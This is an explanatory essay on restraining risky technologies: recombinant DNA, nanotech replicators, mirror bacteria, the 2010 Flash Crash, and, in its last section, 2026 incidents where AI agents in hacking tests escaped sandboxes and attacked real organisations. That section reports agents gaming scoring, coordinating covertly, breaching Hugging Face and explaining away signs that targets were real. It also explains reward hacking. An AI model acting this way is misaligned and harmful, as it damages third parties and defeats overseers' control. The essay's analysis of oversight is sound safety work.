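The scientists at Asilomar made decisions about risks to other people, few of whom were represented there. Science for the People, a group of left-wing scientists, complained that technicians and other laboratory workers would be the first to fall ill and had no say. Senator Edward Kennedy said that scientists had made public policy in private. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff compared the organizers to arsonists who had formed their own fire brigade.

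Luis Campos, a historian of science, says the meeting was messier than biologists like to remember. He told Ornes (2026), in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, that technical discussion crowded out the question of whom the technology would affect, and that participants started writing guidelines only after lawyers brought up their legal liability for accidents. If he is right, the participants acted partly from fear of lawsuits, though people usually credit their conscience.

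Outsiders soon showed that they could assess the research. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT while a board of residents, none of whom worked in the field, studied them. After several months the board recommended letting the research go ahead with a few extra precautions.

The organizers had also kept biological weapons off the agenda. In the early 1970s the Soviet Union had just signed a treaty banning such weapons, but it was starting a large secret programme to develop them, partly by genetic engineering. Scientists who published their work may all have observed the pause, but the people running the Soviet programme did not answer to other scientists or care about their approval.

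### Grey goo and the factory in a box

Drexler's book also introduced the term "grey goo" for the worst case, in which escaped nanomachines turn everything into copies of themselves. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought this fear to a wide audience in April 2000 with his Wired magazine essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*.

Joy argued that nuclear weapons had been controllable partly because they required rare materials and huge industrial plants. Genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, he thought, would mainly require knowledge, so a small group could misuse them. Because their products could copy themselves, a single accident or attack might spread everywhere. He did not trust technical defences such as a protective swarm of nanomachines, which might attack the wrong things, as an immune system sometimes does. He concluded that people should give up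 whole lines of research, and pointed out that the United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose forecasts had first alarmed Joy, replied that a broad ban would sacrifice cures and cleaner industry and drive the research into secret, where the least responsible people would continue it. Joy's own precedent supports the second objection, because the Soviet programme grew after the American one had ended. Joy could answer that hundreds of people in secret laboratories are less dangerous than thousands in open ones, but he had no convincing way to enforce a ban on knowledge.

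In 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix, another nanotechnology researcher, argued in *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* that nobody needed free-living replicators. To survive on its own, a machine would have to find and purify raw materials, extract energy, carry its own instructions and move around, all in a microscopic body. None of this helps a manufacturer. Drexler and Phoenix instead proposed a small factory with rows of tiny fixed arms inside a box. Its owner would supply purified chemicals and electricity, and an ordinary computer would send the instructions.

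Such a factory could make the parts for a second factory, and those two could make the parts for two more, so production could still keep doubling. This growth would be exponential but not runaway, because people would have to order and supply every doubling, and growth would stop as soon as they stopped doing so.

This removed most of the fear without any treaty, because the safer design was also cheaper. A company trying to beat its competitors would leave out the abilities that made replicators dangerous. By contrast, countries wanted the hydrogen bomb for its destructive power, so competition pushed them to build it.

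Some of the danger remains. Drexler accepted that the laws of physics allow runaway replicators and that a malicious group might one day want to build one, though nobody could with the tools of 2004. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes a workshop on safety guidelines for the field, which the Foresight Institute, co-founded by Drexler, had sponsored by then. But no one has tested the argument for safe factories in practice, because no one has built a general-purpose molecular factory of either kind. The chemist Richard Smalley thought that no one ever would, because the arms would be too thick and too sticky to place single atoms. The public probably lost interest in grey goo as much because of doubts that such factories could be built as because of the better design.

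### Bacteria in the mirror

Biology already has free-living organisms that copy themselves, and the newest fear concerns a hypothetical kind called mirror bacteria. Many of life's molecules are chiral, meaning they differ from their mirror images as a left hand differs from a right. Proteins in all known organisms consist of left-handed amino acids, while DNA and RNA contain right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would contain the mirror images of all these molecules. Evolution works in small steps and could not reverse every molecule at once, so mirror bacteria could come only from a laboratory.

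Alone in a dish with suitable food, a mirror bacterium would behave just like an ordinary one. When it met other life, however, molecules that recognize one another by shape would no longer fit. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, Science, 2024) explains how this mismatch could weaken immune defenses. Bacteria regularly enter the body through small breaks in the skin or gut, and the immune system normally clears them. To do so, immune cells must detect the bacteria, cut their proteins into pieces and display the pieces to other cells, which then help to produce antibodies. Experiments show that mirror proteins resist this cutting and do not reliably trigger antibody production.

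The immunologist Timothy Hand, one of the 38 authors, wasn't worried at first because animals can make antibodies against any shape. Ornes reports that he changed his mind when he looked at the receptors that first detect bacteria. They are chiral too, so the body might never start to respond.

Mirror bacteria would also resist much of what kills ordinary bacteria. A virus that infects bacteria needs the cell's machinery to read its genes, and mirror machinery could not read them. Many of the microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to digest mirror ones, and most natural antibiotics would not fit their targets in mirror cells.

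Food would be harder to find, because mirror bacteria could not use most of the sugars and proteins in nature. But some nutrients have no handedness, and *E. coli* can live on these alone. A mirror bacterium could therefore grow, though slowly, and it could still spread because few of its cells would die. In an invented example, ordinary bacteria in a pond copy themselves at a rate of 1 per day and die at the same rate, so their numbers hold steady. If a mirror bacterium copied itself at 0.2 per day but died at 0.1, its numbers would double every week. After a year, one cell would have about seven million billion descendants, unless they ran out of food first. Scientists disagree about the real rates.

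Adamala and colleagues considered a safeguard from the 1970s, making the strain depend on a nutrient found only in laboratories. This would make an accident less likely, but once others knew how to make the cell, they could remove the safeguard fairly easily. Doctors might develop mirror antibiotics for patients, but no one could treat every forest and ocean. The researchers concluded that nobody should create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence shows that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous.

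Others find the danger exaggerated. The biotechnologist Andy Ellington told Ornes that mirror organisms were at "about position 382" on his list of threats to humanity. Some critics point out that certain sugar chains on the surface of germs already exist in both mirror-image forms and that the immune system recognizes both. David Bikard of the Institut Pasteur in Paris thinks existing data indicate that a mirror bacterium could survive in the environment, but he acknowledges that natural surroundings might poison it.

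Researchers can test much of this without making mirror bacteria. The Institut Pasteur suggests putting ordinary bacteria into a synthetic mirror-image environment. If a natural bacterium could live on mirror nutrients, then a mirror bacterium could live on natural ones, because the two situations are mirror images. Researchers could use the same method to test how individual parts of the immune system would respond. It cannot reproduce a whole ecosystem, so some doubt would remain.

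### From enthusiasm to a near-ban

In February 2019 about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest ambitious projects to the US National Science Foundation, and mirror bacteria were a favourite. John Glass, a pioneer of synthetic cells who was there, told Ornes that everybody thought the idea was cool. No immunologist or infectious disease specialist attended. Chemists at Purdue University had briefly pointed out the danger in the 1990s, but few people took it seriously while the technology was remote.

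Outsiders prompted the change. Open Philanthropy, a foundation interested in catastrophic risks, funded the biologist Kevin Esvelt to study biological dangers, including mirror bacteria. In 2022 Esvelt took his worries to the microbiologist David Relman, hoping to hear that he was wrong. Relman asked ecologists and immunologists to find a flaw in the argument, and none found one. The group that formed around them spent late 2023 and early 2024 trying to disprove the danger. Kate Adamala, who had shared the first American grant for work on mirror bacteria, co-wrote the warning, as did Glass.

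The response has been unusually quick, even though the scientists who gave the warning thought the technology was at least a decade away. After a meeting at Asilomar in February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement against creating mirror life. Two of the scientists who gave the warning wrote in Think Global Health in 2025 that, to their knowledge, all research aimed at creating it had stopped. Experts at a conference at the Institut Pasteur that June agreed that mirror organisms should not be created and urged funders not to pay for the work.

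UNESCO's bioethics committee has since called for a precautionary worldwide moratorium. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) describes few benefits and possible catastrophic harm. In March, the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board called the risks "extraordinarily high" in *Mirror Life* and proposed a global forum to agree on red lines.

The United States Government (2026) made the firmest decision on 20 July, when it banned federal funding for research that could make biological agents more dangerous. A footnote extends the ban to the creation of mirror organisms. The policy does not forbid privately funded work; doing so would take an act of Congress. It also leaves most purely computational research unrestricted. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* points out that no global ban is in force.

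Nearly everyone involved agrees that research on single mirror molecules should continue, because they can't multiply and some make long-lasting drugs. They disagree about the steps between those molecules and a living mirror cell. Adamala would stop short of making mirror ribosomes, the structures that build a cell's proteins, because she thinks the remaining steps would then be fairly straightforward. Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China, wants to develop them because they could produce medicines more efficiently, and he considers a living mirror cell far beyond present science. In *Building Decision Points Into Research’s Slipperiest Slopes*, Evans, Callender and colleagues (2025), two of whom had signed the warning in Science, call for a more nuanced public conversation about such intermediate technologies.

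Earlier in 2026, researchers at the University of Minnesota, where Adamala works, built a non-mirror synthetic cell from non-living chemicals. It could copy its genome, grow and divide for a few generations, though it was not fully alive. A method for building ordinary cells from scratch would also work for mirror cells, so a ban on making mirror cells becomes harder to enforce as the earlier steps get easier.

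### The twins of 2018

Biologists' record so far looks encouraging, but an agreement among them has also failed. In 2015 UNESCO's bioethics committee said that doctors should edit human genes only "without enacting modifications for descendants", as UN News (2015) reported. That year an international summit of scientists in Washington declared it irresponsible to use edited embryos for pregnancies until the method was safe and society broadly agreed.

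In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos to make them resistant to HIV. Saez (2018) wrote in *UN Biodiversity Convention Agrees On Precautionary Approach To Synthetic Biology* that the news took the world by surprise, although several American scientists had known about his plans or suspected them. Some had urged him to stop, but none had warned the public. Chinese guidelines prohibited what he did but carried no serious penalty. In 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally, and China later made implanting edited embryos a crime.

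He thought he was acting within the rules. He cited a 2017 report by the US National Academies that accepted such editing in principle under strict conditions, and he believed he was meeting the need it described. The statements on mirror life also make an exception if research shows it to be safe, but they don't specify who would decide that, so an ambitious researcher could decide it alone.

Almost every laboratory able to edit embryos had respected the agreement, and it failed because one did not. The consequences were serious for the children, but they stayed within a few families, and other scientists had time to condemn the experiment and tighten the rules. With a mirror bacterium, there might be no time to respond. A 2026 report by the research institute RAND, summarized in Homeland Security News Wire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, argues that the first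 successful experiment could also be the moment when containment becomes impossible. As with states and the bomb, the more laboratories can build such a cell, the more likely it is that at least one will try.

### When a field can stop itself

Where a substitute exists, restraint does not depend on every researcher being unselfish. Researchers would lose little by giving up mirror bacteria, because chemists can already make mirror molecules without them. Similarly, a factory in a box could do the useful work of free-living nanomachines. The 1974 pause on some engineered-DNA experiments delayed research by a few months. By contrast, He Jiankui, who created the first gene-edited babies, expected fame and thought he was helping families affected by HIV. Demand for edited children continues, and in 2025 an American start-up raised $30 million for research on embryo editing.

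Researchers can also stop work more easily while their field is small. In 1974, few laboratories could recombine DNA, their leaders knew one another, and anyone who broke the pause would have had trouble publishing the results. The same is true of mirror biology today, but it may not last. According to The Straits Times, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argued in January that a sufficiently powerful AI model could greatly shorten the time needed to create a mirror bacterium. Such a model might also reduce the number of experts a project needs, and so the number of people who could refuse to take part or raise the alarm.

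The Soviet weapons programme showed that professional disapproval does not deter a government or group that works in secret. Mirror bacteria should have little military appeal to states, because they would also kill their makers' own crops and children. But RAND warns that someone might reject the scientific concerns or believe such a weapon could be controlled, and it recommends working openly with China to avoid a race.

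Adamala and colleagues suggested monitoring who buys the chemical building blocks of mirror DNA and RNA. Known organisms do not make these, so anyone assembling a mirror genome would have to order or synthesize them. Suppliers could watch for unusual orders, much as inspectors track uranium. But a skilled chemist can make these molecules in an ordinary laboratory, without anything like an enrichment plant.

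## The stock market crash of 6 May 2010: machines faster than their overseers

A mirror bacterium might spread before anyone could respond, and financial markets have already had a small-scale version of this problem. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by more than 5% in about five minutes and recovered most of the loss almost as quickly, while computer programs traded faster than any person could follow. The standard account of this "Flash Crash" is *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, which the US regulators of futures (the CFTC) and shares (the SEC) released that September. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces most of its summary.

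### A sale with one rule

Investors were nervous that day because of the Greek debt crisis. By 2:30 p.m. in New York, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, had fallen about 2.5%. Demand was also falling for the E-mini, a future on the S&P 500 index of large US companies. A future is a contract to buy or sell something at a fixed price on a later date, and investors use the E-mini to bet on the whole stock market or to protect themselves against a fall. Standing offers to buy E-minis had dropped from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion. The market had become less liquid, so a sale of a given size would move the price further.

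At 2:32 a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect shares it already owned. The regulators did not name the company, but it was widely reported to be Waddell & Reed of Kansas. It used a program that aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. When the company had made a similar sale before, using human traders and programs that also considered price and time, the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell. This time they took about 20 minutes.

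The first buyers were probably high-frequency traders and other intermediaries. High-frequency traders are firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and rarely hold much for long. These firms accumulated about 3,300 contracts, then sold about 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44, competing with the fund for the few remaining buyers. After that they mostly traded with one another. In the 14 seconds starting at 2:45:13, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200.

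The regulators compared this to passing a hot potato. It added to trading volume without adding real buyers, and the fund's program sold faster as volume rose. Kyle (2014), in *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash*, describes the result as a feedback loop. A simplified model shows when such a loop runs away. Suppose that the program sells S contracts in one minute, that each of them changes hands m times in that minute (counting the first sale), and that all other trading amounts to B contracts. Then

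sales in the next minute = 0.09 × (B + m × S).

If m is less than about 11 (1/0.09), sales settle at a steady rate. If m is higher, they keep growing until the program has nothing left to sell, even if nobody else trades more than before.

The E-mini fell about 3% in the four minutes before 2:45 and another 1.7% in 15 seconds soon afterwards. By then, standing offers to buy had shrunk to $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level. Other traders spread the fall to the stock market by buying cheap E-minis and selling the shares in the index.

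At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds to prevent a further cascade. When trading resumed, the price steadied, and within about three minutes it had risen by nearly 4%. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, credited the pause with giving traders time to enter new orders. The company had an interest in praising its own safeguard, but the regulators also found that selling pressure eased and buying interest grew during the pause.

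Their figures also support this. The fund's program had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45, so it must have sold the other 40,000 in the next six minutes, while prices were rising. The market could absorb the fund's sales once enough buyers had returned.

### Shares for a cent

The Dow reached its low a little later than the E-mini. Schapiro (2010), the head of the SEC, told the Senate in *Examining the Causes and Lessons of the May 6th Market Plunge* that the Dow lost 573 points in the five minutes to 2:47 p.m., leaving it 9.2% below the previous day's close. It then regained 543 points in about a minute and a half and ended the day down 3.2%.

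Some individual shares fell much further. Procter & Gamble dropped by about 36%. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture, which had opened above $40, traded at one cent at 2:47:54, according to CME Group. By then, the E-mini had been recovering for more than two minutes.

Safety measures partly caused these prices. Many of the firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell shares had programmed their systems to stop if prices moved too far, so that people could check what was happening. Staff then had to decide whether the prices were real, whether the exchanges would later cancel some trades, and whether there had been a disaster they had not yet heard about. Many firms withdrew altogether, while some returned to trading by hand but could not keep up with roughly ten times the usual volume.

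Each firm had good reason to stop, but when many stopped at once, sellers found few buyers. Many investors had placed orders to sell at any available price, including stop-loss orders, which take effect automatically when a price falls below a chosen level. Some of these orders met "stub quotes", offers to buy or sell at absurd prices such as one cent or $100,000. Firms that had to quote prices at all times used them as placeholders and did not expect anyone to accept them.

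Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 levels. The exchanges cancelled them that evening. About 70% of the securities involved were exchange-traded funds, which hold a collection of shares or bonds and trade like a single share. An investor who had sold at half the 2:40 price had to bear the loss, because it was below the 60% threshold for cancellation.

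### Wiener's argument about speed

Fifty years earlier to the day, *Science* had published an explanation of how people could lose control in this way. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, rejected the idea that people always control a machine because they built it. He argued that a machine need not be more intelligent than its users to escape their control. If it works fast enough, it may finish a task before they understand how it is doing it, just as a driver who knows how to brake may see a wall too late to stop.

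Wiener pointed out that the power to stop a machine is useless without timely information. He compared people without it to patients with ataxia, who cannot stand, even though their muscles work, because they cannot feel where their limbs are. When a machine handles data faster than people can, he wrote, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". Its users must therefore make sure beforehand that its goal is what they really want. His example was a bottle factory whose machines maximize production and bankrupt the owner by making bottles nobody will buy.

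The fund's program had a similar flaw. The company presumably wanted to sell without driving down the price, but the program matched its sales to trading volume. Volume is usually a fair guide to how much a market can absorb. On 6 May, however, much of the volume came from programs trading with one another.

Wiener was thinking mainly of machines that learn, such as checkers programs that could beat their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play. The fund's program did not learn, and the fund had about 13 minutes before prices hit bottom, long enough for someone watching the sale to cancel it.

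Wiener's argument fits the market as a whole better. Traders and exchanges had clear goals and could stop their own systems, but they could not understand the situation quickly enough to use that power well. The largest price falls took seconds, while firms needed minutes to work out what was happening. Regulators needed almost five months, partly because investors had made more than 17 million share trades between 2 and 3 p.m. that day.

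### The dispute over causes

The regulators blamed the large sale for setting off the crash in a market that was already fragile. In the 13 minutes after it began, investors reducing their holdings sold more than 80,000 E-minis net, while those adding to theirs bought only about 50,000. The fund's 35,000 contracts exceeded that gap, so without them sales and purchases would have roughly balanced if everyone else had traded the same way. CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton (2010) was more cautious in *Crash Cart*, saying there was "no one culprit", since markets had been jittery all day and buyers were already scarce.

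Economists led by Andrei Kirilenko, who had worked at the CFTC, looked more closely at the high-frequency traders. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues, 2010) used the exchange's records to sort more than 15,000 trading accounts into six groups by how they traded that day. A later version of the paper concluded that high-frequency traders had not started the crash but had made it worse. They bought at first, then sold in competition with the fund and got ahead of slower traders.

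In the final version, published in the Journal of Finance in 2017, Kirilenko and colleagues reported that the high-frequency traders did not change their pattern of trading as prices fell. So their programs had probably not malfunctioned. They traded much as they had on the previous three days, but now there were far too few buyers.

In 2015 American prosecutors said that Navinder Sarao, who traded E-minis from his parents' house in London, had also contributed to the crash. He had used a program that placed large sell orders, then moved or cancelled them before anyone could accept them. This practice, called spoofing, makes other traders expect prices to fall. Prosecutors said his orders made up at least a fifth of all E-mini sell orders for part of 6 May. He pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing in 2016, and in 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home confinement.

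Sarao may have made the market more fragile, but he was probably not the main cause of the crash. He had spoofed on many other days without a crash, and he switched his program off shortly before the steepest part of the fall. He wanted to profit by misleading other traders, which is different from wanting the market to collapse.

These explanations are compatible, because a large sale can start a fall that other traders then make worse. In all of them, each firm's program reacted to what other firms' programs had just done, so no firm could have predicted the result from its own program alone.

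### Automatic brakes, and the morning of 24 August 2015

The United States already had a rule for halting the whole stock market, but it required the Dow to fall by at least 10%, and by more than that at the time of day when the crash happened. On 10 June 2010, five weeks after the crash, the SEC approved a trial of five-minute pauses in trading of any large company's shares that moved by 10% within five minutes. These pauses took effect only after a trade at an extreme price, so a single mistaken trade could set one off.

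The SEC's *New Measures to Address Market Volatility* describes limit up–limit down, the system that from 2013 replaced the circuit breakers introduced for individual shares after the crash. It blocks trades outside a band around a share's average price over the previous five minutes. For most large companies the band is 5% either way, and it doubles near the start and end of the trading day. If the average is $40, nobody can normally trade below $38 or above $42. The band moves with the average, so a share can still lose much of its value, but more slowly. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes. The SEC also lowered the first threshold for a market-wide halt to a 7% fall, measured by the S&P 500 instead of the Dow.

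The new system faced a severe test on Monday 24 August 2015, after sharp falls in Chinese markets. The SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015) gives the official analysis. The largest fund tracking the S&P 500 opened 5.2% down, was down 7.8% by 9:35, and had climbed back above its opening price by 9:40. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports 1,278 trading halts that day. Of these, 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products, most of them funds, while four out of five such products had no halts.

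Exchange-traded funds were vulnerable because their prices depend on the prices of the shares they hold. Normally, if a fund becomes cheaper than those shares, traders buy the fund and sell the shares, which closes the gap. That morning many of the shares had no reliable price yet. The New York Stock Exchange opens trading partly by hand on volatile days, and by 9:35 it had opened only 38% of its S&P 500 companies, according to Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, which reprints much of the SEC's summary. The delayed openings cannot be the whole explanation, because Nasdaq opened on time and a large fund holding only Nasdaq-listed shares also fell much further than its shares.

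The halts also slowed the recovery. The SEC found that 60% of the halts came while prices were rising from their lows (Nadig, 2015, *Key Findings On SEC’s Aug. 24 Data Dump*). Financial Advisor's *NYSE Arca Rules Partly Responsible for August ETF Rout, SEC Says* explains that NYSE Arca, one of the exchanges, allowed only a narrow range of prices when trading in a fund resumed, so a fund that had fallen too far could need several halts to return to a sensible price. ICI, the fund industry's association, thought the limits had worked but the exchanges had failed to coordinate how trading restarted.

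The market-wide halt never took effect, although the leading S&P 500 fund and the total value of the shares it held both fell by more than 7%. The official index fell by only 5.2%, because its publisher was still using Friday's closing prices for New York shares that had not yet opened. This failure was close to Wiener's ataxia, because the exchanges' halt mechanism worked but the index meant to trigger it was out of date.

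The exchanges have since changed some of these rules, including how they set a price band for a share that has no opening trade. The market-wide halt worked as planned four times in March 2020, as Covid-19 spread. It gave investors time to think, but on some of those days prices kept falling after trading resumed because investors were responding to real bad news.

The five-second pause of 2010 stopped all trading in E-minis, because one exchange ran the entire market. The halts of 2015 were harder to manage because they stopped hundreds of funds separately while related shares and futures went on trading. A similar problem had affected Accenture's shares in 2010, when the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some companies and orders went to other exchanges, where there might be even fewer buyers.

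In the Flash Crash, people lost control of only one system, and only for minutes. Nobody could keep prices sensible during that time, although no program was very intelligent and no one is known to have wanted a crash. People could still decide how markets should use the technology, and they changed the rules within weeks. Markets recovered quickly because an exchange had already prepared a pause that a simple measurement could trigger. Such a pause is harder to arrange when nobody knows what to measure, or that a program is misbehaving, as when OpenAI's agents left their test in 2026.

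## AI agents that left their test environments in 2026

In July 2026, some of the AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running the agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that were supposed to have no internet access. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks and measures whether a model can turn a known flaw in a program into a working attack. To pass a task, an agent has to break into a practice target and retrieve a string of characters called a flag. OpenAI had reduced its usual safeguards for the test to see what the models could do.

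### What the agents were after

Many of the tasks may have had no solution. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's models had never solved 198 of them, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the incident. OpenAI had not meant the agents to discuss anything, but they all used the same internal service to install software. On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task left a request for help there, and others found it and replied.

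Over the next five days, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI going through the records. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model, and roughly 5% came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was already selling.

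Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without attacking the target. They could have submitted it and passed, because OpenAI's version of the test did not check how they had obtained it. But some had read the public paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scoring program would check this, so they put most of their effort into making a cheat look legitimate.

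METR found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scoring worked, while OpenAI emphasizes the search for solutions more. Either way, the attack gained them nothing, since they needed only a correct flag.

The agents wrote out their reasoning as they worked, and many noted that the attack went beyond their task. One held back from doing "unauthorized real infrastructure harm" until another agent posted "GO" and a six-minute deadline, which the first agent took as authorization. A small minority refused to take part, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical". When the attack began, 533 agents had been exchanging messages for at least four hours, and more than 90% of them joined it. About 700 agents took part in all.

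### Eleven days

OpenAI had received warnings. In May, during training, agents with tasks they could not complete had started leaving notes in the same service, and by 26 May some had reached the internet, which one of OpenAI's teams noticed. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, but those on call advised that there was no need to stop it. The agents' activity crashed the service on 4 July, and security staff then discovered that agents had taken control of it. The staff closed the flaws they knew about and let the tests resume on 7 July, but agents were back on the internet the next day. OpenAI admits in its technical report that the leaders handling the crash did not realize what the messages between agents meant.

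The agents entered Hugging Face's systems on 11 July and were active there until 13 July. Hugging Face detected the intrusion with the help of its own AI monitoring and shut the agents out. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company said that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack, but it did not know whose. It had already reported the attack to law enforcement.

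On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later an alert went off about OpenAI's own network, where agents had taken over a research cluster. The agents had been on the internet for eleven days by then. The investigation led to Hugging Face on 20 July, and OpenAI made its role public the next day. It had taken OpenAI nine days to learn that the agents had broken into another company.

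The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, copied four private code repositories and took passwords and some internal data. Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered its public models and datasets. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, warns that such findings cover only the records investigators examined, so they do not prove that nothing else left the company. Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

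Hugging Face, not OpenAI, ended the attack on Hugging Face's systems on 13 July by cutting off the remaining agents. Many of the agents' runs had stopped together early the previous day, for reasons METR could not establish. OpenAI shut down the test on 20 July and stopped all use of the research model by 25 July. Ending a run did not undo what an agent had done. On 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased model found keys that the earlier agents had left behind and used them to take over the software service again.

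OpenAI's staff had the power to stop the agents but, as Wiener had warned, could not use it until they understood what was happening. The company already had programs that read its models' reasoning and warn of misconduct, but it was not running them on these tests. It calculates that the current version of these programs would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in.

### What other testers found

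OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the review found three cases in which its Claude models had broken into real organizations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. They did not have to escape, because the connection was open after a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the contractor that built the tests.

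In one test, the fictional target had the same name as a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs and reached a database with several hundred rows of its data. Its reasoning shows that it recognized that the company was real but continued. In another test, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public library, and 15 real systems installed it in about an hour. An unreleased model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real. Anthropic had managed to contact two organizations by the end of July, and neither had noticed anything.

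At first Anthropic called these cases "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to a model failure (the harness is the software around a model). It reasoned that models told they were in a simulation would naturally treat what they found as simulated. In August the company found a fourth case, from January, among transcripts its first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. After a fuller analysis of the first three cases, Anthropic changed its mind about the cause and concluded that its models had explained away evidence that the internet was real.

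The company's researchers tested this by restarting Mythos 5 from points in the original run with altered evidence. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model admitted more often that it might do harm, but it attacked about as often as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The unreleased model's decision to stop was partly luck, because in most reruns it kept going. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models always correctly said first that they were in a simulation, so the lower figure may not predict what they would do outside one.

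The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, detected an incident in its tests while it was happening. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise in July. In ten of them, agents took 19 actions against real people and organizations, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to vouch for it. The project's human maintainer rejected the code, and the institute found no resulting harm. The agents did not escape their test environment, because the institute had deliberately given them internet access.

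OpenAI disclosed another case in which its models broke into a real website that had the same name as the fictional company in a test, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Irregular ran that test too.

In the autumn, an agent outside the big laboratories took customer records from WorkOS, a software company. A security researcher came forward and said the agent had left a test environment by accident, according to Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS AI Agent Escaped Sandbox, Pulled Customer Data* (2026). The main evidence for that explanation is the researcher's own statement.

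### How a score can lead a system past its limits

None of this requires malice. Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the behaviour behind the better scores more likely. In a common version,

strength of the adjustment = score of the attempt − average score.

Suppose a model attempts an impossible task 1,000 times. In 990 attempts it works honestly and scores 0. In the other ten it tries to cheat, and five of these succeed and score 1. The average score is then 0.005. Training compares each attempt's score with this average. The five successful cheats each get an adjustment of 0.995, which makes the model more likely to repeat them. Every other attempt, including any that honestly reports that the task cannot be done, gets −0.005 and becomes slightly less likely. These numbers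 are invented, but training pushes in the same direction whenever cheating is the only way to score.

Researchers call this reward hacking, and it is an old problem. OpenAI's standard example is a program that learned to play a boat-racing game by circling to hit the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a recent OpenAI training run in which agents learned to probe their surroundings more and more often when their tools failed, and sometimes earned rewards for it. One agent that was supposed to recreate a program found a way to copy the original and received a high score.

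Developers also leave many limits unstated because people take them for granted. A student who can't answer an exam question knows not to break into the examiner's office, even though the exam paper doesn't forbid it. Anthropic's instructions did not tell Claude where it could look for the flag. The British institute had not told its agents to leave real people alone, because this had not seemed necessary with earlier models.

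Rewards probably do not fully explain the agents' behavior. Anthropic searched Mythos 5's training for the source of the model's convenient reasoning and found no single cause, and such reasoning did not become more common as training went on. Impossible tasks are not a full explanation either, because some of the British institute's agents targeted real people even though they had the instructions needed to solve the exercise as intended.

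### Could present systems escape for good?

The International AI Safety Report, written by more than 100 experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, addressed this question in February 2026. It used "loss of control" for situations in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. The experts judged that AI systems at the time lacked the abilities needed for this but were getting better at relevant ones, such as working on their own for long periods. They also noted that models were increasingly able to tell tests from real use, which makes tests less informative.

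The Hugging Face incident does not meet that definition, because OpenAI switched its agents off. But it came only five months later, and the agents found unknown security flaws and used them together over several days without human direction.

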